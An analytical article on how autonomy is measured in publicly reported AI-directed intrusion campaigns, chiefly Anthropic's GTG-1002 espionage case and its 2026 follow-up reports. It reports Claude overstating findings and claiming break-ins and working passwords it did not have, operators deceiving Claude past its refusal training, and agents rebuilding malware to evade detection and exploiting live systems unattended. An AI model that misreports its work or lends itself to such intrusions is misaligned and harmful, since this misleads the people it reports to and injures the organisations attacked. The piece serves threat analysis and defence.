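# Autonomy in publicly reported AI-directed intrusion campaigns

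## What an AI-directed intrusion is and how its autonomy can be measured

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system, usually to spy, steal or extort. In an AI-directed intrusion, an AI model does much of the work that human hackers used to do. It searches the target's network, runs commands there, reads the results and picks the next step. An intrusion campaign is a set of intrusions by one actor with a common aim, and the operator is the person or group that sets the AI system to work. The best-known public account is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation against roughly 30 organisations.

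AI companies, security firms and governments have since published many more cases. They describe the AI's part as "autonomous", as a percentage, or in a phrase such as "minimal human input", and these descriptions do not all measure the same thing. Comparing two campaigns requires knowing which work the model did, at which stage, and what a person had to approve.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through the same stages, though operators often return to earlier ones. The operator first chooses a target, which may be a ministry with secrets or any organisation running software with a known flaw. During reconnaissance, the operator lists the target's machines, services and staff and looks for weak points. First access may come through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw. (Security people call a flaw unknown to its vendor a zero-day, and one that is already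 public or has a patch an n-day.) The first machine rarely holds what the operator wants, so the operator moves from it to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. The operator then copies data out of the victim's systems, a step called exfiltration. Finally, the operator uses the data, which an intelligence service does by reading it and a criminal by selling it or threatening to publish it.

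For finer distinctions, security staff use ATT&CK, a public "knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques" run by the American non-profit MITRE (2026). A tactic is an attacker's aim at some point in the operation, such as lateral movement, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The part of the catalogue on company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. Studies that use an older version count 14 tactics, because MITRE split defence evasion into two tactics only in spring 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026) for April.

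ATT&CK is useful for comparing what attackers did, but much less useful for determining who decided to do it. MITRE's entry for the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 lists the operation's techniques, and nearly every identifier would be the same if a person had typed the commands.

### Agents and scaffolding

An agent is an AI model that runs tools and commands in a loop, using each result to choose its next step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

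A model on its own only produces output such as text. Scaffolding is the software around the model that turns this output into action. It gives the model tools, a memory and a sequence of tasks. When the model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it and returns the result to the model. If a job takes more than one session, the scaffolding saves the findings and loads them into the next session. In larger set-ups, a lead agent splits the job among several other agents.

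Some of what looks like the model's initiative may therefore come from ordinary code. For example, a rule can start the next task whenever a scan finishes, without any judgement from the model. Code can also create an approval point, where the system waits for a person to authorise the next stage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of accounts that Anthropic had banned, predicted that scaffolding would come to distinguish the most dangerous actors from the rest better than their choice of techniques does. Operators do not always have to write the scaffolding themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders who run agent frameworks made for penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that organisations commission to check their defences.

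When a model only gives advice, the operator has to read each answer, type the command, look at the result and ask again. The attack goes no faster than that person reads and types, and it stalls where they do not understand the answer. A model that runs the commands itself removes this limit, and one operator can set agents on several victims and leave them unattended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who gave an agent a general goal and often did not understand the victim's systems themselves. A record of the commands an agent ran also normally includes the target's replies, whereas a record of advice shows what somebody asked but not whether they acted on it.

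Attack software could already run without a person in 1988, when the Morris worm spread through thousands of computers. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) uses adaptation to distinguish autonomy from automation, an idea borrowed from robotics. An automated system carries out predefined steps, whereas an autonomous one adjusts to situations that its designers never programmed.

### Four levels of autonomy

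Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in when the agent gets stuck, reaches a risky point or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. A rule from *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in the running of computer services, also suits intrusions well. It sets a system's level by the strongest action the system takes without a new human decision, regardless of the size of the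 model or the number of agents.

Four levels are enough for the campaigns on public record. The last column gives the nearest description in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

| Level | The model | The person | Nearest description by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Answers questions or writes code | Carries out the attack | Conversational help with building malware and other tools |
| Directed execution | Runs commands against the target | Directs each main step | Execution with a person making each targeting decision |
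| Supervised operation | Carries out whole stages | Intervenes only at approval points | Operation for hours or days with minimal human input |
| Unattended operation | Moves from one stage to the next | Approves nothing along the way | The same, in cases where the little input left includes no approvals |

The match is inexact at the highest level of autonomy. Anthropic describes a continuous spectrum that ends at minimal human input, which is still more than none. An attack that paused twice for human approval and one that never paused would both fall at that end, though someone had a set point to stop only the first.

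Writers also disagree about how little human involvement makes a system autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches sets the strictest standard, under which a system cannot reach the top of a 0-to-5 scale if a person can veto its work at any point, even in a review afterwards. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which deals with weapons that states deploy, bases autonomy only on whether a human approves each engagement in real time. A government can authorise the deployment and fix the pool of targets, and the weapon still counts as autonomous if it picks from the pool and acts by itself. If an intelligence service supplies a list of fifty companies, leaves the system running unattended, and later sorts what it stole, the system is autonomous by this second standard. Mayoral-Vilches would probably still count the sorting as human participation.

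### Five measures that can disagree

A level says who had authority. Published accounts more often give some quantity, and at least five are in use.

The share of actions performed by the AI is the easiest measure of autonomy to count, but also the easiest to misread. Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the campaign it disclosed in November 2025, but tactical work does not include choosing the targets. Agents also issue many small commands and repeat the ones that fail, so a simple count of actions gives an inefficient agent a higher score than an efficient one.

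The share of working time compares the hours the model ran with the hours people worked, so it depends on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. An operator who switched to it would lower the model's share of the hours even though the model still did the same tasks.

Counting the decisions that people still make is a more direct measure of control. In the September cases, according to Anthropic, people were still heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Mayoral-Vilches gives an example from lawful security work. The company XBOW's AI flaw-finder reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. XBOW advertised the system as needing no human input, but its security team reviewed the findings before submitting them.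 The difficulty with counting decisions is that someone must choose which ones count. Users may also stop paying attention and give meaningless approvals, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem for systems of this kind.

Time run unattended is how long the system works between one human input and the next. In ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch was about 45 seconds. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reports a "time horizon", which measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled human would need for it, not how long the system runs unattended. METR's figure for a Claude model of that period was nearly five hours. A person may still be watching during a long stretch without input. Experienced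 Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent.

The last measure is who recovers from errors. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributed the limits of autonomous attacks partly to agents that lost track of what they had done or could not get past simple errors without human help. Later cases weaken that generalization. In Anthropic's September report, the Russian espionage actor's agents noticed when security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until it evaded them. Recovery is still worth recording separately, because a single failure that needs a human can halt an operation that otherwise runs by itself.

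### One invented operation, measured five ways

Suppose a small extortion group uses an AI agent to attack a freight company. One member, the operator, spends an hour on Monday evening choosing the company and writing instructions. The agent maps the network for two hours and stops. The operator reads its findings for half an hour and approves the break-in. The agent works from ten at night until three in the morning, finding a way in and moving through the network to the file servers. It works around most of the steps that fail, but at three a stolen login expires and it halts. The operator discovers this at eight and spends half an hour getting it running again. The agent takes two more hours to sort the files and copy out the ones the operator picks. The operator spends a final hour picking those files and writing a ransom demand with a chatbot's help.

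| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of actions | The agent issued 1,960 of 2,000 commands, or 98% |
| Share of working time | The agent worked 9 of 12 hours, or 75% |
| Decisions people kept | 4 of 6: the victim, the go-ahead, the files to copy, the ransom. The agent chose the way in and the machines to move to |
| Time run unattended | 5 hours at the longest, or 10 if the idle hours count |
| Recovery from errors | The agent got past 11 of 12 failed steps, the operator the last |

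An account of this attack could truthfully say that AI executed 98 percent of it, or that people made two thirds of the important decisions. If the model had worked 2.5 times as fast, its share of the time would have fallen from 75 to about 55 percent, even with the same division of labour. The operator's one repair barely affects the first row of the table, but without it the group would have had nothing to sell or use as a threat.

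This campaign does not fit a single level either, because autonomy is a property of each task. Overall, the operation was supervised, since the agent waited for a person before breaking in and before copying files. The overnight stretch was unattended, because the agent went from first access to lateral movement without asking anyone. On the ransom note, the AI gave advice. A real example is the Russian actor that Anthropic labels GTG-20006, a GTG number being the company's tag for an actor it has found misusing its models. A person made each targeting decision for commands run inside victims' networks, while scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and harvested victims' cloud storage with nobody involved. Anthropic's researchers similarly describe the autonomy of lawful agents as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together.

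A high level of autonomy does not mean an attack was damaging. One of the least supervised systems in the September report was a fleet of thirteen agents that mostly collected publicly accessible material on a schedule. Several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

### Who can see what

Evidence about these campaigns comes from five kinds of observers, none of whom could fill in the whole table for the freight company alone.

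An AI company can read its own logs, which record instructions, commands and times, so they suit the first measure and, up to a point, the fourth. The company does not see work that the operator does by hand or with another firm's model. It also sees nothing if the operator runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests from customers' own software into one session, and a human may review the results where Anthropic cannot see it. These gaps make agents look more independent than they are. Anthropic's automated labelling sometimes makes the opposite error, recording human involvement where there was none.

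Incident responders start from the victim's systems. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns for the security company Palo Alto Networks and found agents that used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Responders can establish what happened on the network and how fast. At the freight company they would see activity stop at three and resume after eight, but could not tell whether a login had expired or the operator was asleep or thinking it over. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* adds that the sign of such an intrusion is correlated behaviour across time, systems and organisations, which a single victim is badly placed to notice.

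The attacker's own files can show the most, including stored instructions, scaffolding and the use of several companies' models side by side. After breaches at Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large amount of this material. Dragos, an industrial-security company, helped with the analysis. Its report *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the primary technical executor in an intrusion at a water utility. Across the wider campaign, the attacker also used OpenAI's GPT models, which Anthropic's logs would not have covered. Researchers mainly recover such files from operators who leave them exposed, so the evidence is skewed towards those operators.

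Official counts, such as breach reports to a regulator, cover far more incidents but in far less detail. They can show that intrusions are rising, but they reveal little about autonomy, because victims seldom know whether an AI agent was involved, let alone what its operator approved.

In a controlled test, researchers set the approval points, record every action and can repeat the attack, so all five measures are available. But the researchers also decide in advance how much to delegate, so only the other four kinds of evidence can show how much real operators choose to delegate.

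## The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

### The extortion case that came first

Anthropic had already published one case in which its model worked inside victims' networks. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money not to publish it. The operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

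Claude scanned thousands of possible entry points, helped during live break-ins, reworked malware that security software had caught, sorted the stolen records and wrote customised ransom notes. The criminal set the aims, kept a file of standing instructions and worked alongside the model as it ran. Security researchers call this "vibe hacking". When Anthropic described the espionage campaign in November, it used this case as the comparison. It wrote that people in the extortion case "remained very much in the loop directing operations", a description that fits directed execution.

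The August account is harder to classify. Anthropic wrote in it that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to frame the demands. Claude also studied victims' finances to decide how much to ask for. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reprinted his remark.

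Both descriptions can be true, because a person can instruct a model constantly and still leave it some important choices. In the espionage campaign, people gave instructions much less often than in the other case but still made the final decisions about which data to take, so it is not clear that they gave up more of the important decisions.

### What Claude did at each stage, and what people did

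Anthropic calls the group behind the espionage campaign GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors it. The company noticed the group in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm, and spent the next ten days banning accounts and mapping the operation. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four. Anthropic named no victims, though it told the newspaper that the group had not breached the US government.

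The human operators first built the scaffolding themselves, which split an intrusion into small tasks for several instances of Claude and mostly ran ordinary open-source security tools. Klein told CyberScoop, in *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that building it was the hardest part of the system. The operators also had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work, because Anthropic trains it to refuse requests to help with intrusions.

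Human operators also chose the victims. An operator entered a target and, in Klein's description, clicked a button. Claude then carried out the reconnaissance with almost no guidance. It worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record for each. It catalogued hundreds of services on their networks, then reported back and waited.

The first approval was for exploitation, the use of a flaw to break in. Claude looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, checked that the code would work and summarised its findings for the operator, who decided whether to go ahead. In the example Anthropic published, Claude had already tested the flaw against the target when it asked, so hostile contact began before the approval. Once the operator agreed, Claude broke in and started exploring the internal network without asking again.

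The second approval covered stolen credentials, the passwords and digital keys that Claude collected inside a victim's network. In its overview, Anthropic says people authorised the use of these credentials for lateral movement between machines. In its account of this stage, however, it limits the human role to reviewing the credentials and approving access to "particularly sensitive systems". Under this narrower description, Claude could move between ordinary machines without approval. Claude also worked out by itself which credentials opened which systems.

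People gave the third approval at the end, when they decided which data to exfiltrate and keep. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and graded it by its value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's second example, Claude copied account records, created an account the attackers could use to return, downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. The operator approved the "final exfiltration targets" only after Claude had done all this.

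It is unclear whether the data had already left the victim's network when the operator gave approval. Anthropic wrote that Claude downloaded it to a "local system", which could mean a machine in that network or one belonging to the attackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the catalogue entry for the operation, places the approval before the exfiltration. If the machine belonged to the attackers, the operator was only deciding what to keep. The example shows no separate approval for the new account, which may matter to a spy as much as any one file because it offers a way back into the network.

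Claude kept detailed records throughout, so a different operator could resume an interrupted attack. The group seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

### Testing the figure of 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic has described its best-known figure, 80 to 90 percent, in several ways. In the full report, AI did that share of the "tactical" work. In the summary post, AI performed that share "of the campaign", which seems to include choosing the targets and building the scaffolding. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave Congress two more versions in December 2025. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). In his spoken statement, Graham said the group had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work that previously required humans. In his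 written statement, the figure was a share of the campaign's tasks, and in the rest people reviewed Claude's output and directed it.

The written version is the most precise, but like any count of actions, it depends on how the work is divided. If each small piece that the scaffolding gave to Claude counts as a task, splitting the work into smaller pieces raises the AI's share even when people do the same amount.

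Anthropic cited the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns as the basis for the figure. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. No person could type that fast, so this is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but it does not show how Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90 percent rather than, say, 60 or 99. The company also noted that Claude took in far more data than it produced, and concluded that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. This evidence is weaker, because asking a model for a short summary of a long document produces the same pattern.

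Anthropic gave times for the two examples in the full report, which allows a rough check. The table shows the operator's share of the combined working time.

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8% | 14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4% | 14% |

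The lowest shares come from pairing the shortest review with the longest run, and the highest from pairing the longest review with the shortest run. If longer runs had longer reviews, the operator's share was between 3 and 5 percent in both examples.

Anthropic estimated that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In the examples, the human share of the time reaches 10 percent only near the top of the range and never reaches 20. In the first example, an operator would have had to spend about 27 minutes after a four-hour run to account for a tenth of the total time. These figures can still be consistent with Anthropic's estimate, because the examples leave out choosing the targets, building the scaffolding, and perhaps some of the checking. But "effort" must then mean something other than minutes spent at the approval points, and Anthropic did not explain how it was using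 the word.

Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that the group had used Claude to do the work of "a 10-person team managed by one human operator". This estimate compares the operation with a hypothetical one run entirely by people, so it depends on how quickly those people would have worked. It therefore measures something different from Anthropic's range for human effort, although one manager in a group of eleven is 9 percent, close to the lower end of that range.

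Counting decisions gives a very different result. Anthropic's summary post mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", where "campaign" seems to mean the attack on a single target. The choice of target and the three approvals make four. The operators delegated none of the three approvals, so the campaign's autonomy was zero when measured by the share of approvals delegated, although Claude did most of the work.

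The campaign therefore fits the level of supervised operation. Between approvals, Claude decided which weaknesses to pursue, where to try each password and which stolen files were valuable. The operators also exercised real judgment at the pauses, at least some of the time. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that they would answer "Yes, continue" or "Don't continue", and sometimes asked Claude whether it was sure.

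The group's working hours may also indicate how autonomous the agents were. According to CyberScoop, the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham added that it observed lunch breaks and Chinese national holidays. Anthropic used these hours as evidence that the operators were Chinese. Agents that can run unattended for days would not need to keep this schedule. It may only reflect when people logged in to start jobs and read results, but it could also mean that the agents soon reached an approval point and waited there until somebody came back. Anthropic did not publish the length of the longest unattended run. The longest stretch of AI work in its examples is six hours.

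### Findings that the model invented

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein said Claude also reported getting into an internal system when it had not. The operators had to check its results, which took time and made the operation less effective. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

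Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. Software can test whether a password works without involving anyone. Checking whether a document is really secret is harder, because it requires knowing what is already public and what the intelligence service wants. An operator can therefore remove much of the password problem by improving the scaffolding, even with the same model, but assessing documents depends more on the model's judgement. This evidence concerns Claude as it was in September 2025, and later models may make fewer such mistakes.

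The times in Anthropic's examples also seem too short for the checking that Claude's work needed. An operator can read a summary and approve the next step in two to ten minutes, but carefully validating up to four hours of work would normally take longer. The operators may have done more checking that Anthropic couldn't see, so the company's estimate of human effort could be too low. Or they may have accepted some of Claude's claims without checking them, in which case their approvals gave them less control than the word "approval" implies.

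False claims also make the logs harder for Anthropic to interpret, because Claude's report of a successful break-in doesn't prove that it happened. The count of successful break-ins therefore depends on Anthropic's validation. Anthropic wrote that its investigation had "validated" a handful of intrusions, so it presumably looked for other evidence, but it did not describe the method.

### The criticism and Anthropic's replies

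Anthropic published no indicators of compromise with its report. These are traces, such as internet addresses and digital fingerprints of files, that defenders can look for in their own networks, and security companies often include them in reports of this kind. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no actionable intelligence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that very little of the report was verifiable. Anthropic had not named the tools, described the stolen information in any detail or explained how a security team would recognise an AI agent in its network.

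The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published in October, which did include indicators. Volexity was working from the outside and could only infer that a group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. It based this on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and on some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had its own model's logs but released almost none of the underlying data.

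Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This sharing addresses part of the complaint, but a hospital or small company outside those agreements received no indicators to search for. Publishing them would not have settled how autonomous the campaign was, because indicators, like ATT&CK identifiers, do not show whether a person or the AI made the decisions.

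Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene, and where the model had hallucinated. In testimony, Graham partly answered these questions by defining the human share of the work as review and direction, but did not give the number of tasks or a rule for deciding what counted as one.

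Critics also doubted that the attack was new. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported comparisons with Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit. Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Anthropic agrees about the techniques. Its report described the custom software as an exercise in integration, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally novel methods. Anthropic considers the attack new because a model ran the tools. With a toolkit like Metasploit, which packages known attacks, a person usually interprets the results and chooses what to try next.

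Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the claimed autonomy. He asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and hallucinations. This misreads the figure, which measures the AI's share of the work, not how often it obeyed or succeeded. Claude could have done 90 percent of the work and failed at most of it, and most of the attacks did fail. Ars Technica also judged that automating a complex chain of tasks with so little human interaction "remains elusive". That judgement is now outdated, because some of the operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026 ran for hours or days with minimal human input.

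The low success rate is a better objection. SC Media put it at roughly 10 to 17 percent, based on a handful of break-ins among 30 targets, and noted that this could reflect either good defences or the limits of the AI. Ars Technica asked whether a more traditional attack with more human involvement would have succeeded more often. Nobody can tell from the published evidence, because there is no comparable campaign by people against the same targets.

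For the attackers, though, the effort each attempt takes matters as much as the success rate. If all 30 targets had needed half an hour of review, the longest in both of Anthropic's examples, the reviews would have taken 15 hours, or about two working days, for up to four successful break-ins. The actual effort was greater, since this leaves out the scaffolding and any further checking. But the group could reuse the scaffolding, and adding another target took very little of an operator's time.

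Some of the criticism concerned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that burden its competitors, and Meta had an interest in avoiding them, but neither interest is evidence of whether the 80 to 90 percent figure is right.

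Others found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state-backed group with access to private models would not normally choose one whose maker was likely to catch it. She concluded that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. Graham said the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. The group also took steps to hide where its requests came from, which makes it less likely that it wanted attention.

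Anthropic's attribution to China has had little public corroboration. SC Media noted that the company had not explained its method and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the conclusion at the time. Graham later gave Congress some of the reasons, including the infrastructure the group used to disguise its access, its choice of targets and its working hours. China's foreign ministry said the accusation came without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. MITRE ATT&CK lists a "likely China nexus", but its entry relies on Anthropic's account.

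Anthropic made one factual correction to its summary post the day after publication. It had originally written that the AI made thousands of requests per second. It changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is roughly a thousand times slower but still too fast for a person typing.

The company's descriptions of the human role also varied with the setting. The summary post called the campaign a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein told CyberScoop that the company considered it "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several decision points. The House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".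 This is a better description than the one in Anthropic's post, because the attack stopped for human approval before each of its most important steps.

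## What AI companies reported from their own platforms in 2026

Ten months after it disclosed the espionage campaign, Anthropic described five more intrusion operations in detail. Its September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the newer Fable and Mythos. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) repeated the company's main finding, that people often supervised the work rather than doing it themselves. In these cases, that was true of only some tasks, and it sometimes varied within one operation.

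This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several cases, which critics had noted were missing in November. But outsiders still depend on Anthropic's reading of its own logs to learn how the work was divided between people and Claude.

### GTG-20006: Russian espionage

GTG-20006 is a Russian-speaking espionage actor. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The actor targeted ministries, defence bodies, embassies and think tanks, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Anthropic counted more than 20 targets, including some that appear only in the actor's planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*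 overstates this by describing a campaign that "hit" more than 20 organisations.

The preparatory work needed the fewest people. Agents researched and registered internet domains, set up the servers behind deceptive emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. A person mainly rewrote the stored instructions when a workflow needed refining. Other agents rebuilt the malware after each detection to keep it ahead of security products. Anthropic mentions no approval between these steps, so both jobs appear to have run unattended. It claims only that attackers can outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory".

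Inside victims' networks, a person made each targeting decision, and Claude ran commands, collected passwords and moved between machines. Scheduled jobs renewed tokens and collected data from cloud storage. Anthropic did not explain how much Claude decided in these jobs, which may have been ordinary automation.

The actor took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government technology authority. It also stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the drone's parts, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product.

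In this case, the actor broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels and used their systems to reach guests connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic cites Microsoft as support for the method of theft, but not for how much of the work Claude did.

### GTG-50014: extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

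ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The label GTG-50014 covers several clusters of people Anthropic suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. Each cluster had its own tools and ways of working, so no single level of autonomy describes them all.

Most of their break-ins began with a password or digital key that somebody had left exposed. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for such keys. This search, and a similar one aimed at software developers, led to most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed for that operator. The searching was ordinary automation, and it largely determined who the victims would be, since the operator could only use the keys it found.

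In the report's best-known case, another affiliate broke into a company that sells online software and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering the cloud accounts of over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents performed "nearly all of the work". It did not publish how often the affiliate intervened during those hours, or whether "the work" includes the original break-in. The number of tokens does not measure the agents' skill, because a single copied database can hold thousands.

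Other intrusions were faster. One operator used a token stolen from a developer to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At a technology provider, the operators took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment-card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. At an energy company, they claimed they could control electric car charging in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim, and criminals negotiating a ransom have a reason to exaggerate.

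People in these clusters set the general goals, sold the stolen data and made the ransom demands. In between, they often left the agents to work out what a victim's systems contained and how to get the data out, so the least supervised jobs ran nearly unattended.

### GTG-10007: a workshop for software flaws in Changsha

GTG-10007 is a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations. CyberScoop attributed the whole operation to two undergraduates, but Anthropic describes a larger team with several lines of work. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a government sponsor.

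The group targeted about 50 organisations and kept several jobs running while its members were away. In one job, agents looked for unknown flaws in network appliances. They took the appliances' software apart, formed hypotheses about weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested it on copies of the appliances in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. One such workflow produced more than a dozen zero-days in a month that Anthropic called "possible", which leaves open how many were real. In its lab, the group confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product.

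This kind of work suits unattended operation because an agent can fail thousands of times on a lab copy without alerting anyone, and each test shows whether the code works without a person having to judge it. Inside a victim's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and the result doesn't by itself show whether the code worked.

Reconnaissance ran continuously too. The operators set the initial scope by industry, and each round's findings added targets for the next. The thirteen collection agents that gathered mostly public material were a separate system. Another program scored their output and turned it into digests in the style of intelligence reports.

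The break-ins took more human effort. The operators joined in once they had access, while Claude mapped the internal network, gathered credentials and moved from one machine to the next. They stole hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company. They also reached a retailer's live systems and showed they could make changes there.

Anthropic states that the group did hands-on work only against victims in China. It also reports that the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. If both statements are right, an automated workflow probably took those records, which would be a more serious result than anything the collection agents did. Anthropic does not draw this conclusion, and the group may have been able to reach the records without entering an internal network.

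### GTG-50020: from hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal actor that used to break into hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million, either as a ransom or from buyers. It then turned to the AI industry, where it tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its credentials. In a follow-up campaign, it attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

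The actor targeted thirty companies, seven or eight a day. Anthropic reported that the actor found one path that worked and repeated it with slight changes for each target, which takes much less judgement than planning thirty different attacks. Anthropic did not publish how many of the thirty the actor got into.

GTG-50020 ran two attack systems with different amounts of supervision. In the one that Anthropic calls human-directed, the operator kept a file for each target that set the scope of the attack, then launched parallel agents that looked for weaknesses, re-tested what they found and added it to a report. The other system used a publicly available testing platform, and its agents probed web applications without supervision and were free to exploit what they found on live systems. In the November 2025 campaign, an operator had to approve exploitation first. GTG-50020's second system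 had no such step, which makes it the clearest example in Anthropic's report of unattended operation against real victims.

The actor's stated goal was to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The actor tried more than a dozen methods, and all of them failed.

### GTG-50029: one person and 42 targets

In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got into at most four of about 30. The difference probably has more to do with the victims than with progress in AI, because political groups' websites are usually easier to break into than large technology companies.

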